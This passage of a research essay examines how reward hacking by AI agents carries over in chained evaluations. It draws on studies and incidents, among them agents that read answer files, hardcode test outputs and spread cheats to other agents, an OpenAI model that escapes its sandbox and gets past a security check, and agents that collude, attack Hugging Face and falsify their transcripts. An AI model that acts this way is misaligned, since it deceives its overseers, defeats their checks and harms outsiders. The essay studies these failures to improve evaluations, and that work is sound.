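By the fifth step of a chain, an agent may have forged a file, come across the grader's answers or failed several times. Carry-over is the effect of such events on the agent's later behavior. Evaluators cannot observe it in independent tasks, however many they run, because an agent given only the fifth step has no such history.

The rise that Thaman reports can't be due to one exploit leading to the next, because only the first exploit in a chain affects the chain's integrity score. Only events before that exploit, such as a failed step or the discovery of an unprotected file, can raise the share of chains with an exploit. Repeat exploits still matter for safety, since an agent that keeps cheating can do far more damage in a long project than one that cheats once.

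### Knowledge, patterns and failure

Carry-over can happen in at least three ways. One is that the agent learns where a shortcut is. In the log chain, for example, it might find the grader's files while working on step 1 and go straight to them at step 2, though it may be no more willing to cheat than before.

An agent might also forge a second file because it is continuing a pattern. Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, and another forged file is a likely continuation of a record that already contains one.

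Or the agent might react to several failed honest attempts by trying a shortcut it passed over at the start.

The remedy depends on why one exploit leads to the next. If the agent has learned where the grader's files are, moving them out of reach would make that knowledge useless. If it is repeating a pattern from earlier steps, clearing the record between steps would break the pattern. Neither change would help much if the agent exploits the grader because it keeps failing to complete the tasks honestly.

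### Planted exploits in text games

The most direct observations of repeated exploits come from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which added a mock file system with planted exploits to each of 21 text games. An agent playing Wordle, for example, can guess words normally, or it can search the folders and find a file with the secret word. The program that carries out the agent's commands flags any read of that file, so detection doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

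Other planted exploits use faults in a game's code. In Wordle, the code pads a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, an agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

Automatic detection misses any exploit that the researchers did not plant, and it treats an agent that opens the solution file out of curiosity the same as one that means to cheat. Agents learn from the prompt that they can use the file system and that doing so doesn't use up turns. The Wordle prompt has no rule against reading other files.

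The difficulty experiment used single games, so no agent had an earlier game to draw on. Five models played Wordle with six down to two guesses, the Tower of Hanoi with three to seven disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle that started 5 to 50 random moves from its solution. Each model played ten games at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and games, the share of games with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty, although with ten games per level, a single game changes the rate by 10 percentage points. In one Wordle game with two guesses, the model read the source code, found the fault in how the game handles short guesses, and planned to use it before making any guess. Exploits can therefore become more common on harder tasks even when nothing carries over from an earlier task.

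Models that avoided one exploit often used another. In a wider comparison of 12 models, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited faulty code in 28% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a hidden solution in 1.8% of runs and exploited faulty code in 36%. These rates are per run, and each run had three games. An agent that develops a habit of opening solution files may not go on to exploit other weaknesses.

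### Ten games in a row

The ten-game Wordle runs test the effect of memory by keeping the full record of earlier games in the agents' view. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 20 runs, for a total of 600 games. Only Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never opened the solution file.

The other three models often opened the file only after several games. Once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again in later games. After a model's first exploit, its exploit rate per game was well above its overall rate. The paper calls hacking "addictive" and shows these results in charts, but does not give the rates in the text.

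Because no game depends on another, earlier games can affect later ones only through what the agent remembers. In Thaman's chains, by contrast, an agent at step 5 may remember earlier steps and also have faulty files left over from them.

### Selection without carry-over

A high exploit rate after a first exploit doesn't by itself show that the first one caused the later ones. Suppose half of all runs have a 60% chance of an exploit in every game, the other half never have one, and no game affects the next. The overall rate is 30% per game, but every run with an earlier exploit belongs to the 60% group, so the rate after an earlier exploit is 60%.

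| Exploit rate in this example | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Runs with an earlier exploit | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Runs without one | 30% | 17.1% | 8.3% | 1.5% |

By game 5, a run that already contains an exploit is about 40 times as likely to contain another as a run without one is to contain its first. The whole gap comes from selection, because the runs with an earlier exploit were prone to cheating from the start.

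Models did differ this much in the 12-model comparison, where the share of runs in which a model opened a hidden solution ranged from 0% to 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast). If results were pooled across those models, an early exploit would mostly indicate which model was playing.

However, selection alone does not easily explain the timing of exploits in the Wordle runs. An agent with a fixed exploit rate of 95% per game would almost always exploit again, but it would also almost always start in game 1. Only one run in 400 would reach game 3 without an exploit. For the first exploit to come in game 4 on average, the fixed rate would have to be about 25%, and the agent would then exploit in only a quarter of later games. Late first exploits followed by near-certain repeats suggest that something changed during the runs.

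The change may have been only that the agent learned where the file was. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finding the file in each game and always uses it once it has found it. About half of its runs would have no exploit in the first three games, and every game after the first exploit would also have one, even though the agent's willingness to cheat stayed the same throughout. In one published excerpt, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game and considered whether that would work in the new one.

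Qwen and Kimi fit this explanation too. They did not open the file in the ten-game runs but always opened it when the prompt gave its location. Giving the location may also have implied permission to open it.

If discovery sets the timing, first exploits should come early when the shortcut is easy to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put reference solutions and tests for 89 command-line tasks in a folder called `admin` that the agent could reach. Across 160 runs, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of the run, even though the prompt told agents to avoid unintended solutions. Agents that find a solution probably finish sooner, which would make the exploit appear later as a share of the run, so first exploits may come even earlier than this figure suggests.

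"Addictive" implies that the first exploit makes the agent more inclined to attempt the next. The Wordle runs don't show this. An evaluator would learn more by moving the file between games, because an agent that had only memorised the path would have to search again.

### Mistakes in the record

Researchers can rule out selection by choosing an agent's history themselves. The idea that this history could lead to reward hacking goes back at least to Pan and colleagues (2024), who showed that feedback loops can induce reward hacking in context, meaning without any change to the model's weights (as described in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

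Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used invented histories to study ordinary mistakes. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

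An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error could not carry through the arithmetic and make a later answer wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse with more errors in the history. Showing the model only the most recent turns improved accuracy.

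The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a text as it began. Leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the record may also have helped.

Self-conditioning is a weak explanation for Thaman's results because the exploit rate rose most steeply with chain length in reasoning models, which did not self-condition in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Exploits also differ from mistakes, since an agent may get credit for forging a file but a model gains nothing by adding two numbers wrongly.

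### A planted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran a similar experiment with cheating. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. Each agent was told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Half the agents saw a shared record containing a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, and the other half saw an empty record. All the agents then received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record.

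On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. Each group had 84 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published rates, is about 24 to 52 percentage points. Selection can't explain the gap, because Vaid decided which agents saw the cheat. Knowing a file's location can't explain it either, because each problem had its own faulty test and the agent had to write new code to pass it. But the agents may have learned a general method of cheating and that the checker accepted it.

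The gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were 39% and 32%, with 168 agents in each group, and the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 17 points. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to have required the full conversation. The conversation may have given the agents a pattern to continue, or the notes may have left out the cheat.

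This is strong evidence of carry-over, but it doesn't quite show that one exploit leads to the next. Vaid varied whether an agent saw someone else's cheat, not whether it had cheated itself. In a related experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the same problem. So the agents in the 70% group had probably both seen a cheat and written one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing from the effect of cheating.

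Another experiment came closer by presenting a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 copied it, compared with all 84 when Vaid attributed the same code to a teammate. Both groups were still working on the problem that the code was written for, so they could reuse a working answer. Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). A planted history may therefore have little effect if it doesn't resemble an agent's own work.

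The outcome of a cheat also seems to matter. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In a chain, an agent might likewise be more likely to forge a second file if it hears nothing more about the first than if it learns that the grader rejected it.

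The main tests of carry-over used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which reasoned before answering. Reasoning evidently doesn't stop cheating from carrying over in every model, although it removed self-conditioning on mistakes in Qwen3. Other models may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating also varied by programming problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating spread to 30% of agents within a few rounds on one problem, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

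### Reward hacking passed between agents

Hu and colleagues studied agents that learned to cheat from other agents' code. They first used reinforcement learning to train small open models to cheat on programming tasks. One of these source models usually added a configuration file that caused failed tests to be reported as passed. Another made the test program exit with a success signal before it could record a failure.

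The researchers then showed these submissions to agents without this training, as examples of a teammate's work on other tasks. They counted a new agent's submission as an exploit only if its code contained a known cheating method, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter evaluation. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw three examples of the configuration-file cheat, 51.5% of its submissions were exploits, and when it saw ten, 84.9% were. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% in both cases. Some weaker models also had low rates, perhaps because they could not carry out the cheat.

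Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in a relay. Each agent saw only passing submissions from the agent before it, so only the first saw the original source's work. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheating when the tasks included easy ones. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several relays. It grew in one relay, which started with the source model that made the test program exit early and continued through a series of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Along the way, code comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive.

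A formula gives the condition for growth when cheating is still rare. Let *k* be the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u*₀ the probability that it passes the tests when none is. The share of cheats among passing submissions grows by a factor of about:

*R* = *k*θ₁ / *u*₀

With invented figures of *k* = 5, θ₁ = 10% and *u*₀ = 40%, *R* is 1.25 and cheating spreads. If the tasks are easier and *u*₀ is 80%, *R* is about 0.63 and cheating dies out. The agent is equally ready to cheat after seeing an example in both cases, but cheating spreads when the tasks are harder because there are fewer honest solutions to copy.

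The relay is relevant to choosing between persistent and fresh context in a chain. An evaluator who clears the agent's record between steps still passes on its files, which can contain a cheat and a comment defending it. In Vaid's experiment, handing over only notes removed most of the carry-over. The results may differ because the configuration file works on any task, whereas Vaid's agents had to devise a new cheat for each problem.

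Some agents cheated only after they had failed. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the configuration-file cheat in its first submission. After that submission failed and it received the error messages, it produced an exploit in 14.5% of cases when it had seen three examples and 24.9% when it had seen ten. These rates cover only tasks it had failed at first, so they are not directly comparable with first-submission rates.

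Failure alone had little effect in a related experiment. Thirteen other models wrote code from the plans of an agent that had not learned to cheat, and could revise their work after failed tests. None used the known cheats on more than 1% of problems. When the plans came from the source model that favoured the configuration-file cheat, the rates in the same set-up ranged from 2.0% to 40.9%. Failure seems to have made agents more likely to use a cheat that another agent had suggested, but rarely led them to these cheats unprompted.

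### Reactions to repeated failure

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an effect of failure inside the model. They had three models write stories about everyday work, such as tuning a piano, that was going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They recorded each model's activations, the numerical values inside it as it processes text, and called the average difference between the two sets of stories the task badness direction. A model's activations moved further along this direction when a message reported more failed tests, but not when the same message gave a longer running time.

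The researchers then followed Qwen3.6-27B on an impossible coding task. In 48 runs with cheating, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model first edited the tests. In 48 runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. However, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which others cheated, so no particular level triggered an exploit.

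To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the model's activations. Subtracting the task-badness direction cut the share of runs with cheating from 97% to 39%. On another task, adding it raised the share from 41% to 87%. These changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise before an exploit, so the results may overstate the direction's normal influence. Subtracting even more eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

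The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness rose before exploits on the impossible coding task, but changing it had no effect in a business task whose instructions were unclear about whether copying was allowed.

In Qwen, task badness fell sharply after the exploit, to 0.8% by the end of the run, compared with 5.6% in runs without cheating. If high task badness makes cheating more likely, a successful exploit should make the next one less likely, at least until failures build up again, whereas with addiction it would make the next one more likely. However, each run had only one task, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would have done on a second task.

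An agent may also reasonably conclude from earlier failures that honest code will not pass. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the honest code of six teammates, all of which had failed the faulty test. These agents had no cheat to copy and had not yet failed themselves, but 14% of them cheated, compared with none of the agents with an empty record.

Threats had less effect than evidence of failure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, some prompts included a threat that another model would replace the agent if it lost. Exploit rates changed little, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when threatened.

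Reactions to failure could raise Thaman's rate per chain, because failures can come before the first exploit. If steps are independent and each succeeds at the average rate of 83.1%, about 52% of agents that kept going would have failed at least one step before step 5. But an agent can react only to failures it knows about, and Thaman doesn't say whether agents learn their results between steps. If they don't, an agent would have to notice the problem itself, for instance when its script for step 4 crashes on the file it made at step 3.

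## Chain length compared with other kinds of long work

Thaman's chains are short compared with the work they stand in for. An honest run of a standard step takes a median of 12 tool calls, so a seven-step chain would take about 84. The median run in SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large software tasks, has 2,347 actions, about 28 times as many. If chain length is a good proxy, reward hacking should follow a similar pattern when researchers lengthen tasks in other ways, and short chains should produce the kinds of misconduct that occur in long runs.

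### Code size and hidden tests

The 30 tasks in *SpecBench*, which measures horizon by code size, each have a written specification, some starter code and two sets of tests. The agent can see one set and run it while it works. Each visible test checks a single feature, such as the command that joins two tables in a database. The hidden tests combine features, for instance in a query that joins two tables, groups the rows and then filters the groups. The benchmark defines the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates:

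Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test

Here *s*_val is the share of visible tests the program passes, and *s*_test is the share of hidden tests it passes. The specification covers everything the hidden tests check, so a program that fully meets it should pass both sets and have a gap of zero.

Agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests in most settings, but the gap grew with the size of the reference program, a sample solution that passes every test. The abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text reports about 27 points, measured at the 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds. The trend therefore mostly reflects the worst runs, although the average gap also rose with size.

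Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). *SpecBench* does not specify whether the fit uses individual runs or one value for each task. With one value for each of the 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the growth in the gap would run from about 7 to 47 points per tenfold increase in code size (calculated here from the R²). The benchmark has about 2,000 runs, but repeated runs of the same task add little information about the effect of length.

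### What the gap counts

The larger tasks also have thinner visible tests. The last column of the table is arithmetic from the published averages.

| Lines in the reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| 25,000 and over | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

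An agent that writes a large program gets much less feedback per line, so it can pass the visible tests with more of the work undone. *SpecBench* gives a similar explanation: the connections between parts of a program increase faster than the tests of single features. Each round of work was also limited to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, regardless of the program's size.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores includes honest but incomplete work. In one database task, the agent wrote separate code for each type of command. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces did not share information such as column names. *SpecBench* counts this 65-point gap as reward hacking but acknowledges that the agent did not cheat deliberately. Deliberate exploits were rare in the programs it classified, while unhandled edge cases and features that failed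 to work together were much more common.

Differences between models also suggest that the gap partly measures ability. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger gaps, although all the models did about equally well on the visible tests. *SpecBench* attributes this to more reward hacking by the weaker models. But those models also wrote more programs whose features did not work together, as one would expect from less able programmers who were trying to do the task.

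One program had a gap even though it was developed with a different collection of tests from the benchmark's visible ones. The program was a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap arose because the compiler failed to reject invalid programs. The gap can also mislead in the other direction, since a program that doesn't work at all can have a gap of zero.

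The benchmark did find at least one clear exploit. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, asked to write a C compiler, produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program with its expected output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness used a search program called AIDE to choose among the agent's versions, and AIDE kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The selection process was therefore partly responsible, since it could preserve an exploit that the agent produced only occasionally. Thaman does not describe any such selection in the chains.

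Thaman's classifier would probably flag the table as special-casing, but there is no reason to expect it to flag the database program. Both studies report a rise with length, but they count different things, so the growth of 27 or 28 points can't be used to estimate how much more often agents use exploits in longer chains.

### More rounds on the same task

A small parser and an operating system differ in much more than the length of the work. An earlier version of the *SpecBench* research, included in its appendix, kept the tasks the same and gave agents more rounds to revise their programs. In 43 tasks, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of the program on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model could train with it.

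After 10 rounds, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 rounds, the gap was 57.8 points. This is better evidence that longer effort widens the gap, because the tasks did not change.

Repetition alone could produce a larger rise than the one observed. If each round had the same chance of giving a task a merely apparent improvement, and no task later lost that label, a share of 26.4% after 10 rounds would grow to about 95% after 100. The actual growth was much slower, perhaps because some tasks offered little to exploit or because later rounds sometimes brought real improvements. The measure also counts honest failures, since a program can run faster on its own without speeding up training.

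More rounds did not reliably close the gap in the main benchmark, and the largest gaps often grew. Better visible tests did not always help either. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 in one database task but rose by 25 points in the compiler task. The added tests gave agents more information about what the specification required, but agents still had to be able to write a program that passed them.

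### Deliberate exploits in projects lasting hours

SWE-Marathon has a more direct measure of exploits. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each of the 20 tasks. Helped by a language model, they gave every run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as an attempt, which could be as minor as reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the tests.

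Agents attempted exploits in 179 of the 1,300 runs and submitted them in 132, or 10.2%. They attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted them on ten. None of the exploits earned reward. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers had other agents look for weaknesses and fixed 12 exploits found this way. But the audit cannot detect an exploit that leaves no trace, so the absence of known successes doesn't prove that the tests are secure.

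These agents differed far more than one would expect if length were the main cause. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points in *SpecBench*, depending on the search method. The tasks and model versions differ, but the contrast between Opus 4.7's low exploit rate and Opus 4.6's large gaps is another reason to doubt that the *SpecBench* gap mainly reflects deliberate cheating.

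SWE-Marathon also allows a rough test of extrapolating from chains to longer runs. Five of Thaman's standard steps take about 60 tool calls, and 8.1% of chains of that length contain an exploit. If the chance of an exploit were the same at every call, and each action counted as one call, about 96% of runs with 2,347 actions would contain an exploit. Desai and colleagues found attempts in only 13.8% of runs.

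Part of that difference may come from SWE-Marathon's better defences. Yet even the 0.8% exploit rate in Thaman's hardened environment, if applied to each 12-call step, would imply an exploit in about 79% of runs of the median SWE-Marathon length. Neither prediction is precise, because the two studies used different models and detection methods. But errors this large suggest that an evaluator can't extend a chain's exploit rate to long projects simply by counting actions.

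### Shortcuts that need a long task

Several exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon took 30 to 40 actions or more. In one of Thaman's standard steps, a shortcut that long would take more effort than the honest solution. But measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, attempted exploits on SWE-Marathon's large projects were only 5% to 45% as long as honest runs of the same task.

Adding more steps to a chain doesn't reproduce this situation, because the honest work at each step stays short. The exception is an exploit that earns credit for several steps at once, such as faking the result of a whole data pipeline, which might save 50 calls or more. A chain of small steps may therefore miss elaborate shortcuts that are worthwhile only when they save thousands of actions.

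Agents can also start cheating very late in a run. Desai and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.5 stopped extending its C compiler at about action 513 and began producing outputs to match the visible tests. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash did substantial honest work on a program that runs WebAssembly, a format for code in web browsers, before planning at action 1,505 to recognise the tests and give the expected answers. A chain of about 84 calls would have ended long before either agent began to cheat.

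Gemini 3.1 Pro changed course much sooner on the Kubernetes task. After about 25 actions, it concluded that the honest work was infeasible and planned a way around the tests. A short chain would allow enough actions for such a decision, but it would not include a job that large. These cases show that agents sometimes turn to cheating late, but not how often, because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

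### Opportunity and length

Some of the longest runs had little reward hacking. Desai and colleagues used a language model to identify the main cause of each of 526 failures on ten tasks. The table shows six of those tasks, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Failures analysed | Reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a program that helps code editors understand Java | 61 | 25 | 41% |
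| Build a C compiler | 70 | 19 | 27% |
| Write a fast operation for a graphics processor | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Rewrite a Ruby web application in Rust | 53 | 6 | 11% |
| Move a robotics model to another software framework | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Match proteins between biological networks | 61 | 0 | 0% |

Runs of the protein task typically used about 19 million tokens, compared with a median of 7.6 million across the benchmark, but none of the task's analysed failures involved reward hacking. The Java task had the most reward-hacking failures, although its time limit appears to have been three hours, near the lower end of the benchmark's range.

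Desai and colleagues attribute the high counts on the Java and compiler tasks to test infrastructure that agents found and examined. The protein task has no visible tests, since the agent can check the format of its answer against the instructions. What an agent can find out about the scoring may therefore matter more than how long it works. Ten tasks are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in difficulty and in what a successful exploit requires.

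Network access seems to have mattered less. Fourteen of the 20 tasks allowed it, but every exploit attempt the researchers identified took place on the agent's own machine. An offline chain can therefore lead to the same general kind of attack on a grader.

### How cheating changes a time horizon

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test has more than 100 separate coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

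According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR reported that reward hacking was increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

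| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If cheating counts as success, the model appears to succeed on even the longest tasks, so the estimate is far longer than any task in the set. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

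For the middle estimate, METR discarded the runs with cheating, which left several of its most informative long tasks with no data. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have cheated in every usable run of those tasks. This result, from the independent regime, supports the idea that long tasks can reveal reward hacking.

But METR does not publish the cheating rate for each task length. The long tasks may simply have been harder or had more exploitable tests. METR also points out that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

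Because time horizons depend on how cheating is scored, they are also harder to use for judging whether a chain is long enough. An evaluator might estimate how many hours a chain would take a person and compare this with the model's horizon. A chain that would take a person 20 hours would exceed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under METR's usual method but be much shorter than its horizon if cheating counts as success. Thaman's separate scores for correctness and integrity at least show how often a model cheated.

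### A long-running model inside OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access while it developed new tests and safeguards.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the competition's instructions asked participants to post publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public post. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. Their apparent restraint may therefore have reflected a lack of persistence or skill, so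 a more persistent model might not show the same restraint.

The public post breached instructions, but it was not clearly reward hacking, since OpenAI does not suggest that it raised a score. In a case closer to reward hacking, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them from the evaluation system. When a security check blocked its first attempt, the model found a way past it and openly described what it was doing.

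OpenAI argues that each action in such a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Its response included a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. A chained test could miss this kind of misconduct, however long the chain, if its classifier checked only for particular forbidden actions.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well as runs went on, and says that training them to remember helped the new model stay aligned for longer. An agent that breaks a rule it has forgotten may be no more inclined to cheat than it was at the start. A chain of 84 calls gives an agent less time to forget its instructions, and each new step may bring fresh ones.

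OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives examples but no rates or total number of runs. Its account is good evidence that long runs can reveal failures that earlier tests missed, but it doesn't show how the risk grows with each additional hour.

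### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They describe the events in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

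OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the test's developers had not realised that some of the software flaws could not be exploited.

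Within hours, the agents had found how to produce the expected answer for any of their tasks. They could have cheated successfully at that point, according to METR's understanding of the scorer. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

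That mistaken belief complicates Thaman's explanation of the jump at step 5, which is that hidden checks there may make a shortcut more tempting. In the Hugging Face case, agents that could not see the scoring method responded by investigating it. An agent with 15 minutes would have had little chance to do that, and might have submitted the answer it had or failed honestly.

Cooperation also changed what the agents could do. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the others. Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on shared projects and reached results that METR believes no agent could have achieved alone. Once one agent had set up the main message board, hundreds of others could use it. Tests of isolated agents, however long, would not have revealed this behaviour.

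An exploit rate would also have been a poor measure of the harm. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined the attack (calculated). The agents' actions were not independent and their effects combined, so the harm was greater than a rate that low might suggest in a benchmark.

The incident also raises a problem for detection. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Thaman's classifier and most audits of long runs rely on logs, so an agent that can alter its own record can lower its measured exploit rate. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training.

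### What a short offline chain leaves out

A chain of two to seven steps lacks several features of these longer runs.

| Feature | Example in longer work | Thaman's chains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen subgoals | Agents started projects to study the scorer | The evaluator chooses every step |
| Hours of exploration | A model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox | 15 minutes per task |
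| Network access | A model posted its results publicly | None |
| Other agents | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages | One agent |
| Very long contexts | SWE-Marathon runs used a median of 7.6 million tokens | About 84 tool calls for seven standard steps |

Chains probably understate misconduct that requires a long search, because their runs are short. An agent that needs an hour to find a weakness will appear honest if its run ends after 15 minutes. Fixed steps have a similar effect, because they give the agent little reason to pursue a project of its own, such as learning how the scorer works. When an agent works alone and offline, it also can't pass discoveries to other agents and has fewer ways to harm outsiders. Very long runs also cause memory failures that seven short steps may not.

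Fixed steps can also make a chained test overstate misconduct. In an ordinary project, an agent may reasonably skip a report that nobody needs, reorder the work or return to an earlier part. Inventing a report would be dishonest in either setting, but some changes to the order of steps could be good planning in a project and still count as sequence manipulation in Thaman's chains.

A short time limit may push an agent towards a shortcut that it would not need with more time, and it leaves less time to reconsider. In SWE-Marathon, 47 of the 179 runs with a hacking attempt, about 26%, did not submit a clear exploit (arithmetic). Claude Opus 4.7 made attempts in ten of its 200 runs but submitted an exploit in only one. Some of the agents that made an attempt but submitted no clear exploit may only have looked at a forbidden file, while others may have abandoned a plan to cheat. A benchmark that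 marks a whole chain for any detected exploit doesn't distinguish these agents from those that submitted an exploit.

Being offline and alone can also make it harder for an agent to work honestly. An agent at a company might consult documentation, download a missing tool or report that a task is impossible. If an agent in a chain can do none of these, a faulty file from an early step may leave it to either fail or make up a result. But contact with others can also make exploits more likely, as the Hugging Face case shows, so adding agents or a network connection would not necessarily lower the exploit rate.

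Context length could also change the rate in either direction. If a short chain's whole record stays in context, an agent at step 5 can still see a shortcut that worked at step 2. In a run of millions of tokens, the harness may have discarded it. Vaid's results with written notes suggest that short chains of this kind might overstate how often one exploit leads to another. But the harness could also discard an instruction not to cheat, which could raise the rate in the longer run.

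## A design that could separate the explanations

Comparing short chains with long ones, as Thaman does, can't show whether a rise in the exploit rate comes from repetition, the type of step, carry-over or added ways to cheat. An experiment could separate these causes by giving agents the same steps in every run and varying only the files they receive and the record they keep.

### Four conditions

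| Condition | Files from earlier steps | Record of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct ones from the evaluator | None |
| Files only | The agent's own | Cleared between steps |
| Context only | Correct ones from the evaluator | Kept in view |
| Full chain | The agent's own | Kept in view |

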